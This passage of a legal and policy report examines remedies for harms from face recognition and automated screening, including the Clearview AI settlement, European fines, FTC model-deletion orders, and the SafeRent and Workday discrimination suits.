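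Clearview had far less money. The lawyers for the class valued the company at about $225 million in January 2024, enough to pay $1,000 each to 225,000 people, fewer than 2 percent of Illinois residents. The retired judge who mediated the case said that Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions. A win at trial would probably have bankrupted the company and left the class waiting with its other unsecured creditors. Once damages exceed what a company owns, increasing them does not help the victims or deter the company.

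### A 23 percent stake in the defendant

The two sides therefore agreed that the class would be paid through something close to a shareholding. Members would share an amount equal to 23 percent of the company, or about $51.75 million at the January 2024 valuation. They would get the money only if one of four things happened:

- Clearview sold shares to the public.
- Clearview merged with another company or was sold.
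- The settlement master, a retired judge acting for the class, sold the stake to an investor at a commercially reasonable price.
- The settlement master demanded cash instead, equal to 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the trial court's final approval in March 2025. He had until September 30, 2027 to do so.

The cash demand was the fallback because it did not depend on finding a buyer, but it could be worth much less. If Clearview's revenue were $20 million a year, for example, a demand based on two and a half years of revenue would yield about $8.5 million.

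The Clearview settlement gave ten shares to each claimant in Illinois, five to each in California, New York and Virginia, and one to each claimant elsewhere. Lawyers' fees, which Fortune (2024) reported as an estimated $20 million, would come out first. Suppose 100,000 people claimed in Illinois, 500,000 in the other three states and a million elsewhere. If the settlement paid its full $51.75 million, a claimant in Illinois would get about $71, one in California $35 and one in Ohio $7.

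Two class members, represented by the consumer group Public Citizen, objected that the deal made victims into shareholders who would profit from the surveillance they had sued over. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* adds that class members might give up their claims and get nothing in return. The stake would also do little to change Clearview's conduct. Its owners would lose 23 percent of the value of every part of the business, so the loss would give them no reason to choose a less intrusive line of business.

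### Why the appeals court vacated the deal

On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, vacated the approval because nobody had separately represented people like Ruth. Everyone who approved the deal for the class was from one of the four favoured states. In a fixed fund, each extra share for Illinois makes every other share worth less, so the two groups' interests conflicted. The court accepted that Illinois residents probably deserved more, because their claims were stronger. But it could not tell whether ten to one was fair, because nobody who would receive only one share had agreed to it.

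The court also noted that all eight original class representatives had rejected the settlement, and that the lead lawyers then found four new ones. It called this a potential "red flag" and told the trial court to consider it when reviewing any future settlement.

The judges did not object in principle to paying a class with a stake in Clearview. The payout was uncertain, but the realistic alternative was bankruptcy, and the stake could gain or lose value. But they wanted the trial court to examine Clearview's revenue directly before approving a similar deal, so that it would know what the cash demand was worth.

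The court also accepted the lack of an injunction. A group of states had argued that this made the deal unfair and that Clearview should at least let anyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). The court answered that the Illinois law could not support a nationwide injunction, the other claims were largely untested, and Clearview was unlikely to agree to give up its business model. An earlier settlement had already given the Illinois residents much of what they could ask for.

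The case is back before the trial court in Chicago. As of early December 2026, there is no sign of a new settlement, and the class has received nothing in almost seven years.

### The injunction that limited Clearview's customers

The earlier settlement, reached in May 2022, ended a suit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed against Clearview in an Illinois state court in 2020. It permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies and individuals access to its face database unless it complies with the Illinois law, which effectively requires consent from the people in the pictures. Clearview also agreed not to sell to the Illinois police for five years and to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results.

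Clearview's customers once included private businesses such as the department store chain Macy's, a defendant in the class action. Its only customers now are government agencies and their contractors. The injunction may not have started that change, because Clearview had told a court in May 2020, under pressure from the first lawsuits, that it was cancelling its private accounts. But the injunction made the change permanent and protected people in every state.

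The ACLU settlement gave no money to the people in the database, and it left Clearview's main business, selling searches to the police, largely intact. Illinois residents must send Clearview a photograph to opt out. Clearview has since extended the opt-out program to states whose privacy laws require it, such as California, but Ruth in Ohio cannot rely on it. The product is also becoming more powerful. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes a tool that could follow a face match with automated research into the person's background and associates.

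### Europe's unpaid fines

European regulators have fined Clearview under the GDPR, mainly for collecting people's biometric data without a legal basis.

| Country | Year | Fine | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million | Regulator sought US help to deliver its decision |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million | Attempt to deliver the decision failed |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying | Unpaid |
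| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million | Unpaid, and too late to appeal |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.55 million | Still in the courts |

The EU fines add up to €95.7 million, nearly half of Clearview's value in January 2024. CyberInsider reported that, outside Britain, the company had not paid its fines or stopped processing Europeans' data as of October 2025.

Several regulators also ordered Clearview to delete the data. No regulator seems to have confirmed that it did, and the database has kept growing. The American class action complaint put it at more than 3 billion photographs. Clifford Chance's *Clearview AI appeals the ICO's monetary penalty notice* (2023) gives over 20 billion, and Vlačihová's *60 miliard tváří* gives more than 60 billion for May 2025.

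Clearview can ignore these orders because it has little to lose in Europe. When France fined the company, its chief executive said that it had no offices or customers there and that EU privacy law did not apply to it, according to Fortune (2024). Clearview has also not appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires, which makes it hard even to deliver a decision to the company. American courts will often enforce a foreign judgment that compensates someone, but they traditionally refuse to collect another government's fines. X, which has users and advertisers in Europe, proposed changes after the EU fined it.

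A private claim for compensation might therefore be easier to collect than a much larger fine. Biometric Update reports that one such claim, a class action in Canada, is going ahead despite Clearview's attempts to stop it. People may be able to confirm that they belong to the class by sending Clearview a query.

The fines have probably made European police less likely to use Clearview. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using the software, and any European force signing up today would know that several regulators had found the database illegal. European residents may therefore be safer from searches by their own police, but not from searches by American agencies.

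Max Schrems, who leads the privacy group noyb, wants to pursue Clearview's managers personally. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, where some data protection violations are crimes. The complaint could expose Clearview's executives to personal liability and possibly jail, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The Dutch regulator had already said it would investigate whether it could fine the managers. An executive who wants to travel to Europe has more to fear from a criminal case than the company has from an unpaid fine. Neither effort seems to have led to charges or a personal fine so far.

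### The British dispute over jurisdiction

In Europe, Clearview has fought its fine in court only in Britain, where the dispute is still about whether the regulator had the power to impose it. UK data protection law covers a foreign company if its use of data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview no longer sells to British organisations, and a tribunal ruled in its favour in 2023 because its customers were foreign police and security agencies.

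The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision in October 2025. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc*, Williams, Church and Butler (2025) held that automatically collecting and sorting faces for possible later use can count as monitoring, even if no human is watching. They also held that the law covers a company whose data supports monitoring by its customers, and that having foreign states as customers did not put Clearview outside the law.

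The Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge from October 19 to 21, 2026, and does not appear to have ruled yet. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains that Clearview loses if the judges find that it does the monitoring itself. If it loses, the case returns to the first tribunal to decide whether the fine and the deletion order were justified, so payment could easily be years away.

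Clearview seems to fear the deletion order more than the fine. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports the company's argument that deleting the data could end its business. Clearview may be exaggerating to help its appeal, but the claim is plausible because a photograph rarely shows where the person lives. xAI had the same difficulty with Grok and Dutch residents. To be sure of removing British faces, Clearview might have to remove many others.

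### Illinois reduces its damages

While Europe struggled to collect its fines, Illinois cut back the law that had produced the largest payments. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that a company violates the law every time it scans someone without consent. The defendant was White Castle, a restaurant chain whose workers scanned their fingers to see their pay records, and it estimated that it could owe $17 billion to about 9,500 people. The court acknowledged the problem and suggested that the legislature address it.

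In August 2024 the legislature amended the law so that a company that repeatedly collects the same person's data by the same method owes damages only once. A worker who scans a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, could previously have claimed $1 million for one year of negligent violations and can now claim $1,000.

In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit applied the amendment to cases filed before the change. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect the ruling to lower settlements. Illinois state courts do not have to follow a federal court's reading of state law, so they may still rule differently.

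The amendment weakened a successful remedy, but it mostly removed sums that nobody was likely to collect. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, roughly $1,000 a worker, which is close to what the amended law would give. Victims lose more in bargaining power. A company facing a possible $17 billion has a strong reason to settle quickly, but if its liability is limited to $1,000 or $5,000 a person, it can calculate whether to fight.

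Companies that scan millions of people can still face large claims under the law. Apple faces a class action in Illinois over the face scans in its Photos app, worth up to $32.5 billion (Young, 2026, *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*). That total is $5,000 for each of 6.5 million people, however many times each was scanned. In October 2026 a judge largely rejected Apple's attempt to avoid a trial (Holland, 2026, *Apple can't escape trial in massive class action over photo face scans*). The amendment would not have protected Clearview either, since it could not afford even one payment per person.

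### Deleting the model

A company that trains a model on unlawfully obtained data keeps most of the benefit if it has to delete only the data. Anthropic's settlement, for example, required it to destroy the pirated books but no models. Under the FTC's model deletion orders, a company must identify the unlawful data and the models and other products it built from the data, then destroy them all by a deadline. It must usually confirm in a sworn statement that it has done so. If it lies or misses the deadline, the FTC can seek civil penalties.

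The FTC first used the remedy in December 2019 against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had collected data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz. The order covered the data and any "algorithms or equations" derived even partly from them. But the company had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and did not contest the case, so the order probably had very little effect.

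The 2021 Everalbum case was a better test because the company was still in business. Its photo storage app, Ever, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they turned the feature on. The FTC alleged that the feature was on by default for most users, and that Everalbum had combined millions of faces from users' photos with public datasets to train software it sold to other businesses. Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, the face data of users who had not consented, and the models it had trained on users' pictures.

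Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, called the order an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let companies keep technology built on misused data. The order's effect on the company is less clear. Everalbum had by then closed the Ever app and renamed itself Paravision, and it said it had already released a new face recognition model trained without Ever's photos. Users received no money.

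### Rite Aid and the false alarms

The Rite Aid case concerned the use of face recognition more than its training. From 2012 to 2020, the pharmacy chain ran face recognition in hundreds of stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. It kept a database of their pictures, many of them blurry security camera images, and the system sent an alert to employees' phones when someone in a store appeared to match one. The FTC sued in December 2023, alleging that the system had produced thousands of false matches. Over five days, a single picture triggered more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country.

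The FTC alleged that Rite Aid employees followed customers, accused them in front of their families, called the police, and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. It also alleged that false alarms were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods, and that Rite Aid had not tested the system's accuracy before using it.

Rite Aid settled without agreeing with the allegations. The order bans it for five years from using face recognition for security or surveillance in its stores. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the images it had collected and any models or algorithms derived from them. It also had to tell outside companies that had received the images to delete them. If it uses a similar biometric system later, it must test it, tell people when it adds them to a database, and stop if it cannot control the risks.

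Deleting a shopper's picture helps her if she was put on the list by mistake, because no camera can match her to it again. But the order came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system. The ban also soon lost its practical effect, because Rite Aid went bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores in October 2025. The order may still influence other retailers by showing them what the FTC expects of such a system.

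### Why the shoppers received no money

The main reason is *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a unanimous Supreme Court decision of April 2021. For decades the FTC had won refunds for consumers under a provision that allows courts to issue permanent injunctions. A lower court had ordered a payday lender to pay $1.27 billion under it. The Supreme Court held that the provision allows injunctions but not monetary awards.

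The FTC can still obtain refunds by suing a company that broke one of its specific rules, or by winning an order in its own administrative process and then showing a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Neither route suited the Rite Aid case, because no FTC rule governed face recognition in shops and the company's alleged conduct was more careless than fraudulent.

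Two other obstacles would have remained even without the AMG decision. Rite Aid was already in bankruptcy when it settled, and refund programs normally return what people paid, while the wrongly accused shoppers had suffered humiliation and fear. They would probably do better suing for defamation or false imprisonment themselves, if they could afford to.

The FTC began ordering model deletion before the decision, in the Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum cases. The decision made the remedy more useful because it left the agency with fewer ways to take back what a company gained.

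### Model deletion in 2025 and 2026

The FTC has used the remedy less prominently since then. In January 2025, days before the change of administration, it finalised an order that required Gravy Analytics, a location data broker, to delete its historic location data and the products built from them, with some exceptions. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to review its past orders and seek to drop any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, an AI writing tool that could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr order had banned a service and did not require the company to delete a model, but a company facing a deletion order could now also argue that the order unduly burdens innovation.

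In March 2026 the FTC settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of giving an outside company nearly three million users' photos in 2014. The settlement bars OkCupid and its owner from misleading people about privacy. It does not bind the company that received the photos, so it cannot require that company to delete anything. The FTC does not appear to have ordered a leading AI developer to destroy a model in either year.

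### Is the penalty proportionate?

Wilf-Townsend argues in *The Deletion Remedy* (2025) that model deletion can be grossly disproportionate. Deletion orders usually cover any model built "in whole or in part" from the unlawful data. Suppose a model cost $100 million to train on 100 million pictures, and the developer obtained 1,000 of them unlawfully. Those pictures account for 0.001 percent of the data, or $1,000 of the cost, but the developer would lose the whole model.

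Deterrence alone cannot justify destroying the whole model in this example, even if supporters are right that remedies must be harsh because regulators catch so few violations. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of getting caught. If that chance is one in a hundred, the right penalty here is about $100,000, a thousandth of what deletion would cost.

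A better reply is that the developer controls the records, and outsiders usually cannot tell how many pictures it took unlawfully or how much those pictures contributed. A rule based on proportion would therefore reward a company that kept poor records. The threat of deletion gives developers a reason to track where their data came from. A developer that keeps good records can retrain without the unlawful pictures, which may cost much less than building the first version. The FTC's cases also look less extreme than the example, since users' photos were central to what Everalbum built.

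Wilf-Townsend would keep the remedy but have courts ask the questions they traditionally ask before granting an injunction, such as how much the company knew, how the hardship to each side compares, and whether a narrower order would work. That seems right for large models trained on a mix of lawful and unlawful data, if the developer has to prove how small the unlawful share was. This approach would still allow deletion in a case such as Everalbum's.

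### Who bears the burden?

Christina Lee argues in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2025) that deletion has a different problem, since the company that bears the loss may not be the one at fault. She distinguishes deletion ordered because a developer misused data to build a model from deletion ordered because someone used a model harmfully. In both cases, several companies may be involved in the supply chain, and destroying the model can hurt customers who did nothing wrong while the company most at fault loses little.

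Rite Aid fits her argument. The FTC's order did not bind the two outside vendors that supplied the software, so they could keep selling it to other shops even if it was inaccurate. If the fault instead lay in Rite Aid's bad photographs and untrained staff, destroying a vendor's model would have punished the vendor's other customers for Rite Aid's mistakes. The ban on Rite Aid's own use was the part of the order that best matched the harm.

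One answer is that product recalls have the same side effects. Regulators order carmakers to recall dangerous parts even though this inconveniences drivers and dealers who are not to blame. Innocent customers can also claim against the supplier under their contracts. The recall comparison works well when the model itself is dangerous, but less well when the model is safe and someone obtained its data wrongfully, because deleting the model then protects nobody from injury. Lee concludes that courts and regulators should consider a remedy's effects on the whole supply chain, and that they need a wider choice of remedies.

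Neither criticism would be a strong objection to a deletion order against Clearview, because its product consists almost entirely of the photographs in dispute, and the same company collected them, built the software and sells the searches. The obstacle in the United States is that few states clearly forbid taking photographs that are already public, as Clearview did.

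## Automated screening of tenants and job applicants

Many landlords and employers buy software that scores applicants, who seldom see their scores. A rejected applicant often gets only a short refusal, or no reply, and cannot tell whether a human or a program turned her down. The shoppers whom Rite Aid's cameras misidentified at least found out that someone had accused them.

Suppose Ruth, who is 52, applies for 40 teaching jobs and gets no interviews. The other candidates may have been better, or the schools' software may have marked her down for her age. She cannot tell which from her own rejections. She would have to compare the results of hundreds of applicants, and only the schools and the software company have those records.

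### The iTutorGroup settlement

An early case began in 2020, when iTutorGroup, which hired Americans to teach English online to students in China, rejected an applicant. She sent the same application again with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, sued in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over.

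iTutorGroup settled in 2023 for $365,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The money was for more than 200 rejected applicants, so the average payment was at most about $1,800. The company also promised new policies and training. But it had already stopped hiring tutors in the United States, so these would matter only if it started again.

This case was unusually easy to prove because the alleged rule mentioned age. Most screening software probably contains no such rule, but it may rely on information linked to age or race, such as graduation year or credit history. American law can treat this as discrimination too, under the doctrine of "disparate impact", which covers practices that disadvantage one group without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. Proving disparate impact usually takes statistics about many applicants.

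### Louis v. SafeRent

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, learned that software had played a part in the rejection of her rental application when an email about the application mentioned a "third-party service". She had a housing voucher, a public subsidy that a housing authority pays directly to the landlord. In May 2022 she and another voucher holder, Monica Douglas, sued SafeRent, the company that had scored them.

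SafeRent's software gave each applicant a score from 200 to 800, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louis v. SafeRent Solutions, LLC*. The score relied heavily on credit history and eviction records and ignored housing vouchers. A voucher covers more than 73 percent of the rent on average, according to Cohen Milstein's *Louis, et al. v. SafeRent Solutions, et al*, a case summary by the plaintiffs' law firm, so a tenant with old credit card debts may be a much safer choice than her score suggests. Relying on credit history also affects racial groups differently. The same summary cites median credit scores of 612 for Black consumers, 661 for Hispanic consumers and 725 for white consumers.

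SafeRent argued that fair housing law did not apply to it because landlords made the final decisions. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the discrimination claims go ahead. She accepted that a screening company could be liable without being a landlord, since the plaintiffs alleged that property owners had relied on the score alone. The parties settled before formally exchanging evidence. SafeRent denied wrongdoing, and no court has decided whether the score was discriminatory.

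### What the tenants received

Kelley approved the settlement in November 2024, 30 months after Louis sued. SafeRent agreed to pay up to $2,275,000, but less than half was for tenants. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts' *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Attorneys' Fees and Costs* (2024) awarded the lawyers $1.1 million, the most the agreement allowed. The other $1,175,000 went into a class fund, which also had to cover $10,000 each for Louis and Douglas and the cost of administering claims.

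The final number of claimants does not seem to be public, but Cohen Milstein's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Unopposed Motion* (2024) cites SafeRent's estimate of 3,300 to 4,200 class members and expected administration costs of $110,000 to $135,000. That leaves a little over $1 million to share.

| Share of the class that claimed | Number of claimants | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
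| Everyone | 3,300 to 4,200 | $240 to $320 |
| 25 percent | 825 to 1,050 | $970 to $1,270 |
| 9 percent, the median in the FTC's study | 300 to 380 | $2,700 to $3,500 |

The true figure is probably nearer the lower rows, because few consumer settlements attract claims from most of the class. Black and Hispanic tenants who belonged to both of the settlement's overlapping groups got one and a half shares. ABC News' *Class action lawsuit on AI-related discrimination reaches final settlement* reports that Louis ended up in an apartment that cost $200 more. If that is the monthly difference, a $3,000 payment would cover it for 15 months and a $300 payment for six weeks.

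SafeRent held no data on race or vouchers, so the claims administrator had to contact everyone in Massachusetts whose score had fallen below a landlord's threshold for acceptance, more than 18,000 people. Claimants had to show or swear that they had held a voucher, and those in the race-based group also had to declare that they were Black or Hispanic. They did not have to prove that a fairer score would have got them the apartment.

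### What changed in SafeRent's product

The *Class Action Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) also restricts SafeRent's use of the score for five years. SafeRent may no longer give a score or a recommendation to landlords who use its "affordable" model, which many landlords used for voucher holders. Landlords who use its other two models must certify that an applicant has no voucher before they can see a score. SafeRent can bring back scoring for voucher holders only if the National Fair Housing Alliance (a civil rights group) or a similar body finds the score valid for them.

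The agreement leaves two gaps. SafeRent may still send landlords an applicant's ordinary credit score from another company, along with the underlying records, so a landlord can keep rejecting voucher holders over old debts. SafeRent also does not have to check whether a landlord's certification is true. But the landlord now has to weigh the records, and may decide that the voucher matters more than the debts.

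The settlement probably changed the product outside Massachusetts as well, because the limits in the agreement apply to SafeRent's "customers" and do not mention any state. The Verge's *AI Landlord Screening Tool Will Stop Scoring Low-Income Tenants After Discrimination Suit* (2024) also reported the change as general. However, only Massachusetts applicants belonged to the class, and Cohen Milstein describes the protection as covering voucher holders there. If the change did apply in every state, a voucher holder in Ohio would be screened with the new product but get no money from the settlement, and she would keep her right to sue over the old product.

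The settlement very likely caused this change, since SafeRent had defended its score in court and the agreement lists each new step. But the agreement's five-year term ends by early 2030, and it does not bind competing screening companies.

### Mobley v. Workday

A much larger case concerns Workday, whose software many big employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the company in 2023 (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He alleged that its software had kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied, which suggests that no human had read his application.

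Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. Federal employment law applies to employers, employment agencies and their "agents", and Workday said that it was none of these. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because it does not find workers for its customers. But she held that it could be an agent, because Mobley alleged that employers had given its software part of their traditional role of deciding whom to reject.

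This rule makes sense because an employer may not know about bias in a vendor's model and cannot fix it. The rule also has a sensible limit, since a company that sells spreadsheets would not become an agent just because an employer sorted applicants in one. It is harder to decide whether Workday's features are closer to a spreadsheet or to a recruiter.

On May 16, 2025, Lin preliminarily approved a nationwide group for the age claim, open to applicants aged 40 and over. Age claims use a "collective action", which people must join, whereas an ordinary class action includes its members unless they opt out. More than 15,000 people have joined. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue, so those who joined are a tiny share of those who could have.

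### Workday's defence in late 2026

In June 2026 Workday lost another attempt to have claims dismissed (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The plaintiffs then asked to represent wider classes alleging race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10 Workday asked Judge Lin to refuse and to break up the age group, whose members would then have to sue individually. She will hear both requests on March 9, 2027. No court has found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone, and no applicant has received money.

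Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments against the class action. The three features at issue are Candidate Skills Match, which compares a résumé with a job posting; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Two companies built them, and each customer decides which to switch on and how to set them up. Workday therefore says that a court would have to examine every job separately to decide whether its software acted as the employer's agent.

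Workday's most serious objection is that it sees no evidence that its software scored most of the people who joined the lawsuit. The plaintiffs' statements describe applications to 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 that had not, so the features could not have caused the rejections at roughly four in five of these employers. Workday adds that both kinds of employer rejected or ignored applicants. This point is weaker, because most applications fail at any employer. A useful comparison would show whether older applicants fail more often than younger ones where the features are on.

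The plaintiffs' expert has not made that comparison because the data Workday handed over do not include applicants' ages. SafeRent's records had the same gap. Courts should be careful about counting this against applicants, since doing so would reward vendors for not collecting data that could reveal bias. The people who joined the age-discrimination claim know their ages, and a court could order an analysis of their applications.

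### Why an order against a vendor reaches further

More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software. If Judge Lin found that one of its features screened out older applicants and ordered Workday to fix it, the change could reach every customer that uses the feature, including employers that nobody has sued. The EEOC's settlement with iTutorGroup affected only one company's hiring.

Suing the vendor also lets applicants challenge a single model as a group. But Workday replied that its customers use different settings, and if those settings produced the bias, an order against Workday would have to restrict what customers can choose. Employers could also still reject older applicants themselves, so suits against vendors and employers work best together.

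Workday does not appear to have changed the three features because of the lawsuit.

### New York City's audit law

New York City has tried to reveal bias before anyone sues. Since July 2023 it has required employers that screen candidates with software to get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell candidates about the software. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500 per violation, and each day of use is a separate violation, according to Mills (2026), *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. An employer that ignored the audit rule for a year could owe about $547,000. But if the chance of a fine were 1 percent, the expected cost would be less than $5,500, which is probably less than the price of an audit.

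Few employers seem to have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports for 18 (about 5 percent) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3 percent). The rest did not necessarily break the law, which applies only when software replaces or substantially assists human judgment. Employers decide for themselves whether theirs does, so an outsider cannot tell an employer that uses no such software from one that has ignored the rules.

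The city's enforcement did not fill this gap. The New York state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Enforcement that relies on complaints works poorly here because applicants who receive no notice do not know they have anything to complain about.

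Better enforcement would still leave problems. The required audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so an employer could pass one while using software with the bias that Mobley alleges. An employer whose audit finds bias does not have to stop using the software. The finding may also help rejected applicants sue, which gives employers a reason to decide that the law does not cover them.

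### Colorado's AI discrimination law

Colorado passed a broader law in May 2024. Developers and deployers of AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a home or a loan would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers would also have had to explain a rejection and offer an appeal. But only the state's attorney general could have enforced these duties. Technology Law's *Class Action Risks from New AI and Consumer Protection Laws*, on a law firm's blog, cites the Colorado law as an AI law that expressly rules out private suits.

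The law never took effect. The legislature first postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the US Justice Department joined the challenge. A federal court put enforcement on hold later that month, after the attorney general agreed not to enforce the law for the time being.

In May the legislature replaced it with a narrower law that is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions, explain unfavourable ones and offer a human review. Only the attorney general will be able to enforce it, as with the first law. The first law has given rejected applicants nothing more than two and a half years after it passed, although they can still sue under older discrimination laws, as Louis and Mobley did.

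Connecticut has strengthened its older discrimination laws. Since October 1, 2026, an employer there cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by pointing to its use of AI, according to Mills. This makes it easier to sue employers, but applicants must still find out for themselves that they have a claim.

Relying on officials also exposes applicants to changes of government. In January 2023 the Justice Department and the federal housing department supported Louis's case against SafeRent. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a low priority, though private plaintiffs can still bring them.

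### Harms that only a group can prove

Screening software can harm a group even when no member can prove that it harmed them personally. Suppose it selects 300 of 1,000 younger applicants for interviews but only 200 of 1,000 equally qualified older ones. Without the bias, it would have selected 300 older applicants, so the group lost 100 interviews. But nobody can tell which 100 of the 800 rejected older applicants would have been selected.

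Each of the 800 applicants has a one in eight chance of being among the 100 who lost interviews. A civil court normally asks whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 800 would lose if they sued separately. Together they can prove that 100 interviews were lost. If one interview in five leads to a job, and each job would have paid $10,000 more than the applicant otherwise earned, the group lost $200,000. A court could divide that equally and give each person $250. American courts have occasionally divided lost pay in a similar way when they could not tell whom an employer would have hired.

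If the damages were divided equally, 20 people who each lost $10,000 would get $250 each, and so would 780 people who lost no job. But the company would pay for the harm it caused, whereas under individual suits it would pay nothing. A court can issue an injunction ordering changes to biased software without knowing whom the software harmed. Lawmakers could also make a company liable for using software with an unlawful bias, without requiring proof that the bias caused a particular rejection.

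### When nobody can measure the loss

Violations of the new AI and consumer laws often cause no loss that a court can measure, and private plaintiffs usually cannot claim the civil penalties that go to the state. The blog Technology Law, which is written for companies facing these suits, concludes that without a remedy there is effectively no right. It compares the suits to claims under a California law against fake discounts. In a case against the department store Kohl's, a judge ended such claims because each proposed measure of the shoppers' loss was either legally invalid or came to zero.

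The objection is persuasive for duties to disclose. If an employer fails to tell Ruth that software will score her, she cannot show how the missing notice harmed her, particularly if she would have been rejected anyway. The objection is much weaker for discrimination itself, which deprives people of wages or, as in Louis's case, makes them pay higher rent.

Statutory damages would solve the problem for disclosure duties, as they did for face scans in Illinois, although lawmakers would need to keep the totals in proportion. A federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, may already provide them. It gives people the right to see and dispute the reports that companies sell about them, with damages of $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation. In January 2026 job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring software company, arguing that its scores are reports of this kind. If the courts agree,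 applicants could ask to see their scores and correct mistakes in them without proving discrimination.

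## Court declarations against government algorithms

Job applicants who suspect a hiring program of bias have to show that it harmed them, or at least people like them. People whom a government scans or scores can sometimes make the simpler argument that officials had no legal power to use the system that way. A court that agrees may issue a declaratory judgment, which states that the use was unlawful but does not order anyone to pay damages or stop.

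A declaration can work against a government because officials need legal authority for what they do, while a company may do anything the law does not forbid. If officials carry on, the next person affected can bring the same challenge and will probably win. Governments that respect the courts therefore usually comply without an injunction. They can do so either by scrapping the system or by rewriting its rules. Australian, Dutch and British courts issued declarations about government algorithms within nine months of each other, with very different results.

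### Bridges v South Wales Police

In 2017 South Wales Police began trials of live face recognition, in which software compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of people the police want to find. The cameras scanned Ed Bridges, a former councillor, while he was shopping in Cardiff that December, and again at a peaceful anti-arms protest in March 2018. He sued with support from the campaign group Liberty and lost in the High Court.

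On August 11, 2020, Edward Bridges won on three of his five grounds of appeal. In its order in *The Queen (on the application of Edward Bridges) v The Chief Constable* (2020), the Court of Appeal declared that the scanning interfered with his right to private life in a way that was not "in accordance with the law". It also declared that the force's assessment of the data protection risks was inadequate, and that the force had not met its legal duty to consider discrimination.

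"In accordance with the law" means that rules must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), a later High Court case, explains that the Welsh rules had two gaps. They did not properly limit who could go on a watchlist, since one category was simply "other persons where intelligence is required", and they gave no criteria for where the police could put the cameras. As for discrimination, the force had never checked whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities. The manufacturer had kept the necessary details confidential, but the Court of Appeal held that this did not excuse the police.

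Bridges failed to persuade the court that the scanning was disproportionate. The judges considered the effect on him negligible because the software had deleted his data almost instantly, and they did not think that scanning many other people made it more serious. But critics fear that people will stay away from protests if the police scan the crowd, and a court will miss that harm if it considers each scan separately.

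Bridges received the three declarations and nothing else. The court awarded no damages and issued no injunction, and each side paid its own costs.

### New rules and more cameras

The chief constable called the ruling "a judgment that we can work with" (Biometric Update, *Live biometric facial recognition use by South Wales Police ruled unlawful*). The force paused its use of the cameras, although the pandemic would have kept them mostly off the streets anyway. It resumed trials in Cardiff on March 19, 2022, 19 months after the ruling. *South Wales Police to resume trial deployments of live facial recognition technology* (Jacques, 2022) quotes a senior officer who hoped the new policies would be "designed to withstand the most robust legal challenge".

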